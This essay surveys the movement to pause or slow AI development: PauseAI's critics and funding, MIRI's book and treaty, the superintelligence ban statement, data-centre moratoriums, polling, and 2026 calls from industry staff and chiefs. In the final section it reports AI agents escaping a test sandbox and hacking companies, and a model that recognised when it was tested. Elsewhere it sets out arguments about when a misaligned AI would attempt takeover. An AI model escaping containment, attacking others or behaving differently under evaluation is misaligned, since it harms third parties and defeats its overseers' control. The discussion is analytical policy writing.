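Several readers said Elmore was attacking people who agreed with her. One of them had worked with her staff on a project defending grassroots lobbying, and she accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another reader thought people simply disagreed about how the public would react to a pause campaign, how much safety work is possible inside AI companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement was more fundamental, because effective altruists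 assumed that AI safety means staying on good terms with the companies.

A third reader checked the forum's numbers and found that PauseAI US had ranked well in its 2024 donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a pot of money, though it just missed a share. Many of Elmore's posts had high scores, as did some of her comments attacking the movement's closeness to AI companies, but her most sharply worded posts did worse. She answered that these votes came from younger and less involved people, while the core community that controls jobs and grants opposed her. That is possible, and the movement's survey neither supports nor refutes it, since its questions were about causes and not about a pause. But her answer does mean that her quarrel is mainly with the movement's institutions.

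Her complaint about the protests is fair, though limited. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts about 10,000 people as actively involved worldwide, so 300 more of them would have doubled the London march. But small crowds were not the main concern of critics in a long discussion on the forum in November 2024, which Eevee (2024) started by asking *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*

### What the critics object to

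Marcus Abramovitch thought PauseAI had chosen the wrong policy. He argued that registers of models, tests for dangerous abilities and security rules all slow companies down and each have other benefits, while a pause only slows them down. He also thought a pause of any meaningful length was extremely unlikely. Greg Colbourn, a donor to PauseAI, replied that the other measures achieve nothing unless a company has to stop when a test finds danger. His argument supports a conditional pause better than the immediate one PauseAI wants.

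Barnett, who had already counted lost cures and prosperity against a pause in 2023, now put a price on delay. If holding AI back by five years reduced existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, he would oppose it. If it reduced the risk by ten points, he might campaign for it. Some rough arithmetic helps to locate the threshold between those two cases. About 300 million people die in five years. Suppose that AI arriving five years earlier would have saved a tenth of them, which is a guess. A pause then costs 30 million lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it breaks even if

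reduction in the risk of extinction = 30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Barnett's first case would save 80,000 lives in expectation and his second 800 million, which puts them well on opposite sides of the threshold for justifying a pause. Longtermists would accept a pause for far smaller reductions in risk. Another commenter quoted Nick Bostrom's estimate that a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, and Barnett doubted that many people believed this literally. Colbourn and Søren Elverlin both thought a five-year pause would reduce the risk by about ten percentage points. If they are right, a pause can be justified without longtermism.

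Other critics disliked the protests. Abramovitch said that protesters made everyone working on AI safety look juvenile by calling AI executives evil. When Elverlin pointed out that the video he had linked did not show this, Abramovitch conceded that he might have misremembered. The protesters had chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was reckless. Ben West, who had organised the 2023 debate, considered this tame for a protest. Abramovitch still thought the chants would put off onlookers who knew little about the subject.

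The user Matrice Jacobine argued that PauseAI copied the climate movement without having the scientific consensus that made that movement persuasive. Without one, Jacobine wrote, a protest about extinction is like a climate protest in the mid-nineteenth century. Colbourn thought the late 1980s were a better comparison, since scientists had already testified to the US Senate about AI's dangers, as the climatologist James Hansen did about warming in 1988. Elmore added that campaigners help to create a consensus by treating an issue as serious and answering the industry's attempts to confuse it. Expert agreement should depend on the evidence itself, though campaigners can draw attention to that evidence.

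Jacobine also feared that allies with other grievances would pull PauseAI towards policies unrelated to extinction, such as limits on image generators. PauseAI's own proposal gives this fear some support, because it includes a ban on training AI with copyrighted material. A director of the Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms, but he says the branch keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction. One attendee of the London march who favours such alliances was troubled that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned extinction.

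Another user, Jason, gave the best answer to this worry. He argued that if people concerned about extinction are too weak to steer a coalition, they are probably also too weak to defeat the AI companies alone.

### The case for a movement

Fournes and his colleague Matilda da Rui replied to the sceptics in a mid-2026 EA Forum post that was also a fundraising appeal. They asked readers to imagine an expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament. The politician is convinced but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and no voter has ever written to her about the subject. They argued that a better briefing would not help, but hundreds of letters from her constituents might, because the letters would make it safe for her to act on what she already believes. They said that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the Parliament, had told them at their Brussels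 conference that she agreed with them but wanted more public support.

They named five conditions for a pause: public demand, agreement among experts and officials, political will in several major powers, a technical plan for enforcement, and people ready to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI would work on public demand, political will and readiness for a crisis, and leave most of the work of persuading experts and drafting policy to others. This answers the complaint that its volunteers lack political experience, since voters do not need expertise to write a letter. It also answers part of the objection that a pause is unattainable, because politicians who hear from worried voters may pass milder laws.

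Some supportive readers had doubts. One pointed out that PauseAI Global doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build frontier AI. An Australian organiser replied that governments influence one another and that Australia has ties to both countries. The reader guessed that an American initiative would still be about three times as likely to produce a treaty as an Australian one, but admitted he had no evidence for the figure.

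Another reader passed on a warning that more skilled politicians might take over the public anger that campaigners stirred up. American reformers created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, but the railways arguably came to use it to suppress competition. AI companies could likewise support a "pause" that exempted their own safety research and stopped everybody else. Da Rui answered that good design can guard against this. She wanted a clear demand worded to make any tampering obvious, a balance between central and local control, members who watch for manipulation, and a nonpartisan approach. These measures may protect the movement, but they could not stop a government from adopting the slogan and writing its own exemptions. Other readers made the stronger reply that public anger about AI is growing anyway and somebody will organise it.

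### Who pays for pause campaigns

PauseAI Global has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October, and a new donation then added about two months. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI UK, which was raising money separately, had about three months of funding left. In late 2024 Elmore put salaries at PauseAI US at $260,000 a year, with perhaps another $30,000 to $40,000 for events and running costs (*AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*). A year later PauseAI US had a budget of $440,000 for a staff of three.

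The known grants show where the money overlaps with effective altruism.

| Recipient | Source | Amount | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmore, before she founded PauseAI US | Donors from Giving What We Can | About $400 to $10,000 each | Members of an effective altruist organisation |
| Elmore, before she founded PauseAI US | Lightspeed Grants | Not stated | A rationalist programme that Jaan Tallinn mainly funded |
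| PauseAI US, 2024 | Manifold for Charity | $100,000 | Passes on other people's donations, many from effective altruists |
| PauseAI US | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not stated | Tallinn supplies most of its money |
| PauseAI US, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $200,000 | Tallinn is a co-founder; its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin |
| PauseAI Global, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Not stated | As above |

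Elmore described her earliest donors in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists the 2024 grant. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists the latest grant, which equals nearly half of her yearly budget. Effective altruists therefore helped to start PauseAI US, and Tallinn's network has helped to sustain it. Coefficient Giving, which has far more money than any of these funders, does not appear among them.

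PauseAI and effective altruism are also linked through people. Colbourn founded a residence in Blackpool where effective altruists could live cheaply while working on their projects. PauseAI's German branch looks for local leaders partly through effective altruist groups, and PauseAI Global appealed for money on the EA Forum in 2026. Elmore admits that she cannot disentangle her work from effective altruism.

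### Do funders avoid PauseAI to protect their access?

Elmore says that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore pause advocacy. She now believes it was serving Anthropic's interests. More broadly, she accuses effective altruists of rejecting a pause in order to protect their reputation with AI companies and their access to them.

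There is decent evidence that people in the field care about access. Abramovitch objected to the protests partly because they would not build "the necessary bridges". When PauseAI UK's supporters discussed whether it should accept anonymous gifts, one reason they gave for secrecy was that some donors also fund think tanks and insiders who do not want to be associated with grassroots campaigners. Open Philanthropy also had ties to Anthropic that could have influenced it, through Dustin Moskovitz's investment and Holden Karnofsky's marriage.

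The specific accusation is much weaker. No public document shows that Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down for Anthropic's sake, and Karnofsky published a different reason that year: he wanted a pause but expected campaigners to get a worse one. American tax law also makes it awkward for private foundations to pay for lobbying. A better counterexample is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Programmes that he mainly funds have since paid Elmore as an individual organiser and, later, PauseAI US, so a stake in the company does not prevent a donor from paying people to campaign against it.

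A wish for access need not be corrupt either. Someone who thinks the best chance of preventing a disaster is to advise companies and governments has an honest reason to avoid offending them, though the effect on PauseAI is the same whatever the motive. Coefficient Giving recently gave $50 million over two years to Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety work. That is more than eighty times what PauseAI Global has spent in its entire history. Coefficient Giving has been very reluctant to fund people who call for a moratorium, which counts against the belief of some critics of effective altruism that it secretly wants one.

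### StopAI and the law

Critics of PauseAI sometimes blame it for what StopAI has done. Jacobine, for example, complained in 2024 about blockades of AI companies' offices, but it was StopAI members who blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office that autumn. Police arrested several of them. A reader of Elmore's post also confused the two groups when discussing protesters who interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer, but the reader then corrected the mistake. Elmore replied that she had expelled StopAI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts, and that they had more or less stolen PauseAI's name.

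StopAI wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and its members practise civil disobedience, deliberately breaking minor laws and accepting arrest. PauseAI holds only lawful protests and would allow such systems if people learned to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Both groups officially reject violence. In November 2025 StopAI expelled one of its co-founders and warned the police about him, saying that he had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence.

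PauseAI Global regards any association with violence as the one failure it might not recover from, and promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Its leaders also refuse to present their marches as acts of defiance. They want politicians looking out of the window to see ordinary voters, and even a nonviolent blockade would spoil that impression.

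## The call to ban superintelligence and its supporters outside effective altruism

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the case for a halt to a much wider public than PauseAI's marches had. Soares is president of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A month later Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope signed a call to ban superintelligence. By then a third campaign was stopping data centre projects across the United States, for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

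### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title literally. They argue in six steps that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding of them.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and people may build it soon. The authors give no date, since they are arguing about what happens if somebody succeeds.
2. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can write a goal into those numbers or reliably find one there.
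3. Good performance in training does not settle what a system will want elsewhere. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. An AI's goals could come apart from its training in the same way.
4. Very few goals are best achieved by keeping people alive. A superintelligence would not need to hate anyone to kill them. It would only need another use for the land, energy and materials they live on.
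5. Humans would lose a conflict with it.
6. There is only one real attempt. Developers can learn from the mistakes of a weak AI, but if the first AI strong enough to take over is misaligned, nobody survives to correct the error.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that nobody has solved alignment and that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he complained that the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* strings together one improbable event after another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that the AI in the story tries many plans and expects some to fail. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3% of the time, but an AI that can try ten such plans independently has a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. That calculation assumes nobody switches the AI off after its first failure.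 Marcus expects people to fight back at that point, so whether the AI could keep trying matters more to this dispute than the number of steps in the story.

### The treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI released to accompany the book, says that members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI which laws would help. In November, MIRI's governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a coalition led by the United States and China.

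The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. In practice, this ban on superintelligence therefore includes an indefinite pause on frontier training.

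The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. The two thresholds are a hundredfold apart, and

3ⁿ = 100 when n ≈ 4.2

If research continued, in just over four years developers could match what the largest permitted training run would achieve today, using a run too small to require monitoring. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

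Verification would depend mainly on tracking chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. Governments would trace them through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spying, then move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside those facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Research is harder to monitor, but the team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so officials could interview them. Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and if those failed, members could disrupt their projects by other means.

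The agreement has no end date. Its restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a several-year record of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. The team thinks this could take decades. It accepts that a secret project might defeat the agreement and that no government yet has the will to sign it. If only the United States halted, Chinese companies would catch up in perhaps six months.

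Matthew Barnett warned in 2023 that enforcing a long pause would plausibly require a police state. The MIRI team answers that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would give one to ten people unrivalled power. But this could happen only if the company could control what it built, which MIRI considers very unlikely. The comparison is therefore most persuasive to people who are optimistic about alignment, who have the least reason to want the treaty.

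### MacAskill's objections

William MacAskill posted a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X, where it received more than 100,000 views. He first disputed the book's comparison between AI development and evolution. He argued that AI developers try to make systems that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution was not trying to make animals that would still maximise their offspring after inventing contraception. He added that developers can test a model in thousands of settings, partly inspect its workings and train it away from seeking power. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepted that developers have tools evolution lacked but thought companies in a race would use them to fix symptoms rather than underlying problems, noting that some safeguards had failed as soon as users switched to Portuguese.

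MacAskill also disputed step 6. He thought that if AI improves gradually, people can use each generation to help align the next, and that the book skipped this crucial period. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier argued that the book depends on a sudden jump in ability. Defenders pointed out that the AI in the book's disaster story stalls at around human level. Bensinger compared gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day, because the general's behaviour while he is too weak to stage a coup reveals little about what he will do later. Bensinger also doubted that an AI weak enough to trust would be clever enough to solve alignment.

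MacAskill's most original objection was that a misaligned AI might prefer a salary to a rebellion. Suppose a salary gives it 1 unit of resources, taking over the world gives 100, and a failed attempt gives nothing. An AI that values every unit equally will rebel if its chance of success is above 1%. A cautious AI might value resources by their square root, so that 100 units are only ten times as good as one. If p is the chance of success, it rebels only when

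p × √100 > √1, that is, when p > 10%

This could make moderately capable systems safer. It would do little against a superintelligence, since p would be close to 100%. Bensinger added that obedience is also risky for the AI, because humans might replace it. If the AI expects only an even chance of being paid, it will rebel at 5%.

MacAskill called the ban "extremely unlikely to happen" and warned that stopping the leading companies could let others catch up. He also thought it distracted from more achievable measures. Bensinger replied that calling a proposal unlikely can make it so. He added that nobody would calmly put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

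The quarrel was partly a misunderstanding. Bensinger had concluded that MacAskill wanted governments not to intervene, and apologised when others told him this was wrong. MacAskill then wrote that it would be "extremely valuable" to have the option of slowing AI down later, and supported monitoring computing power. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10% and favours pursuing many partial remedies together. For now, however, he leans slightly towards faster development, partly because it would alert society earlier, though he says he often changes his mind about this.

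MacAskill and MIRI therefore disagree most deeply about whether anything short of a halt would work. MacAskill thinks a range of smaller measures would each reduce the risk, while MIRI thinks they would barely change it. He also fears that MIRI's message drives people away. He described a wealthy person who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but dismissed it, thinking "AI safety" meant stopping AI. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was to blame. If he was right, this was a negative radical flank effect, but one conversation is weak evidence for it.

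Other effective altruists were divided. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who also sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, called the evidence for imminent extinction "far from airtight". Mowshowitz doubted that Robinson had read the book. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, recommended the first two parts to a general audience and advised skipping the part on policy. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, made a video presenting the book's argument, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

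### MIRI's money

MIRI's relations with effective altruist funders were uneasy from the start. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, published a long explanation of why he did not recommend donating to the institute. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 but stated strong reservations about its research. Larger grants followed in 2017, 2019 and 2020, bringing the total to roughly $14.6 million, part of which came from another donor. The 2020 grant, $7.7 million over two years, appears to have been the last.

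MIRI and Open Philanthropy then diverged. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that its main line of technical research had largely failed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in April 2022. It was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but his despair about alignment was real, and MIRI turned to campaigning for a halt. Open Philanthropy went on funding alignment research and policy work that assume development will continue. MIRI could afford to break with Open Philanthropy because it had received cryptocurrency worth about $20 million from Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous donor in 2021. When it next appealed to the public for money, in late 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

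Effective altruist money therefore helped keep MIRI running during its years as a research institute. But its largest funder from the movement had stopped giving before MIRI drafted a treaty or published the book.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement far shorter than its 2023 pause letter. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

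Under the second condition, the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because of what it would do to jobs or human dignity. This makes it easier for people who never think about extinction to sign. The text doesn't specify who would measure consensus or buy-in, and it includes no limit on computing power or plan for enforcement, so someone could sign it and still reject MIRI's treaty.

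More than 1,300 people had signed when Gizmodo published *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, and the total later passed 100,000. The table groups some of the best-known names.

| Background | Signatories | Links to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy funded research by Bengio's and Russell's groups; none known for Hinton |
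| Clergy | Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Pope | None known |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | None known |
| Democrats and the left | Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Gordon-Levitt endorsed MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* |
| Other public figures | Mike Mullen, a retired US admiral; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | None known |
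| Business | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson | None known |
| Entertainers and royals | Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan | Fry endorsed the same book |

An endorsement on a book jacket is a very weak tie to effective altruism, and most of these supporters have no visible tie. Bannon, who wants the American government to put Americans first, also rejects Peter Singer's principle that distance makes no moral difference. His hostility to the Chinese Communist Party would make it awkward for him to support a treaty run jointly by the United States and China.

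The organiser is closer to effective altruism than most of the signatories are, through its link to Jaan Tallinn. Signing took a minute and committed nobody to further work, so the list is good evidence that one demand appeals to very different people, but not that they coordinate.

### Religious, labour and populist reasons

Religious leaders had begun to speak about AI before the Statement. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as posing similar challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". That month the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Donald Trump to win the AI race without building autonomous machines that nobody could control. Like MIRI, they worried about losing control of AI,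 but they based this concern on the belief that God gave humans responsibility for the world, and they wanted America to keep competing.

Bannon objects to AI on both religious and class grounds. His programme *War Room* has a regular correspondent on transhumanism, the ambition to improve or replace the human body with technology. He also warns that AI will destroy entry-level jobs while enriching a few companies. The conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA also carried a report on the Statement. Both differ politically from most effective altruists who answer the movement's surveys.

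Unions mostly want control over how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, launched a programme in October 2025 that emphasises collective bargaining, retraining and limits on surveillance at work. The Teamsters have repeatedly sought laws requiring a human driver in heavy autonomous lorries. Unions and the campaigners against extinction share an opponent when a bill would restrict AI companies, as in California. But a ban on superintelligence would do little for drivers and other union members who could lose their jobs to much weaker systems, which MIRI would leave legal.

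### The movement against data centres

The campaign against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, has won the most concrete victories. It began in town halls, and it still relies on residents who object to particular projects, with environmental groups connecting these local fights. In December 2025 Food & Water Watch and more than 230 other organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one that same month, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose it. Some Republicans also want limits. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has proposed letting communities refuse data centres.

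The research project Data Center Watch counted 142 groups opposing data centres in 24 states, and estimated that local resistance had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium, and dozens of other towns and counties have since passed their own. Maine's legislature approved the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, covering large data centres until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a project she supported in the town of Jay.

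The objections to data centres are mostly practical. Utilities build power stations and lines for them and may spread the cost over all their customers. The official market monitor for the grid region from New Jersey to Illinois attributed $9.3 billion of one year's costs to data centres. Many sites also use large amounts of water for cooling or take over farmland. They employ many people during construction but few afterwards, so building unions often support projects that the neighbours oppose.

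These complaints are also older than the current argument about AI. In 2019, when few politicians had heard of superintelligence, Amsterdam and Singapore both stopped approving new data centres because of pressure on land and electricity. That is strong evidence against the idea that effective altruists are behind such moratoriums.

The remedies differ as well. A company can answer most of the neighbours' complaints by paying for its own power, recycling its water or moving to another state, but none of these steps makes its next model safer. MIRI's treaty, meanwhile, would let huge data centres keep running existing models under inspection. A national moratorium on construction would slow the growth of computing power and so could help both groups, although companies might build abroad instead. Sanders connects the two causes more than anyone else in Congress. He talks mostly about jobs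 and billionaires, but he has also asked whether humans could lose control of the planet to AI.

### What the polls measure

Pollsters have found majorities for nearly every restriction they have asked about. Campaigners commissioned two of the four polls below. One was the Future of Life Institute's own, released alongside the Statement, as Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reported. YouGov conducted the other for ControlAI, a British group that wants superintelligence banned. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competition with China, and Quinnipiac University ran its own survey. The wording is paraphrased.

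| Pollster and date | Sample | What people were asked to support or oppose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Banning the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% support |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% support |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Not building superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% support |
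| Same poll | 2,000 US adults | Robust regulation of advanced AI | 73% support |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Nearly 1,400 US adults | An AI data centre in their own community | 65% oppose |

Gallup's result is the highest partly because its question was about keeping rules even if they might slow progress. The result does not mean that 80% want a slowdown for its own sake. The question also did not mention other drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead, and mentioning them would probably have lowered support.

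The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it once it is proven safe. Few respondents are likely to defend building something dangerous before it is shown to be safe, so the condition makes agreement easy. In an invented example, 20% of the public want superintelligence never built, 45% want it only after proof of safety, 30% want it built under regulation and 5% want no restrictions. A campaigner could truthfully report that 65% oppose building it now, while a company could truthfully report that 75% would accept it under the right conditions.

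ControlAI's question had no such clause and still drew 60% support, so the wording cannot explain all of the support for a ban. But the respondents were British, and they may have taken "smarter than humans" to mean anything from a chess program to a machine that runs the world. Poll results on the 2023 pause letter had also varied with the pollster and the question.

None of these questions measures how much people care. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI. A small industry that cares strongly can defeat a majority that doesn't, which may explain why campaigners against data centres have won more than those who want to ban superintelligence. A proposed data centre has a specific location and a scheduled council vote, and people who live nearby attend.

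## The 2026 calls from AI company staff and chiefs to slow down

In the summer of 2026 people inside the AI industry began to call for a slowdown, which until then mostly outsiders had wanted. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared.

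### The staff letter

A week later, on 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated" to mean that AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They feared that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

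The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this explained why so many people signed. Someone who considered a slowdown premature could still support preparing for one, and nobody had to endorse a view about extinction, which the letter does not mention.

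Some signatories had serious doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

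Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. By the first evening, 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google had signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. That was roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their employees, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Although Anthropic's employees were overrepresented, about half the names came from its competitors.

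### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, made a much angrier case. On 8 or 9 September (reports differ) he announced on X that he had quit. Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and argued that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies "more viable".

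Two Anthropic researchers publicly supported his account of what AI developers believe. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Guardian that the company had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* reprinted the Guardian report.

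### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the staff letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

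He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

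The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae pointed out that this step lets others watch Anthropic without slowing it down. The steps that would slow it down all depend on other people. Coxon had complained of this race, in which each company waits for the others.

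The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* questions whether anyone could verify the third step. Amodei wanted a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and compared it to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators could tell the difference if a company let them in, but China would have to let them in too. The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would address this by moving nearly all advanced chips into monitored facilities, which is far more intrusive than anything Amodei proposed for his own company.

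Other company heads responded within hours. Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay "points to the right path forward", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build a better one.

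There was already some evidence that a company under competitive pressure will not hold back for long. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway.

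### How a slowdown differs from PauseAI's pause

Under Amodei's plan, companies could keep training stronger models but would take longer between them to test and align each one, though he did not say how much longer. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". PauseAI's treaty, by contrast, would bar anyone from training a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee its safety.

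He also said he had rejected the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He said studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought researchers could learn so much from the models of 2026 that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

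How severe a slowdown would have to be depends on when it starts. Suppose companies at full speed would reach a dangerous level of capability in T years, and want d extra years first. They then have to work at a fraction of full speed:

speed = T ÷ (T + d)

If the danger is two years away, gaining two more years means working at half speed. If it is six months away, gaining two years means working at one fifth of full speed, which might feel much like a pause. The formula assumes steady progress, so it understates the problem if AI is speeding up its own development. The formula is also a good reason to build the tools early, as the staff letter requested.

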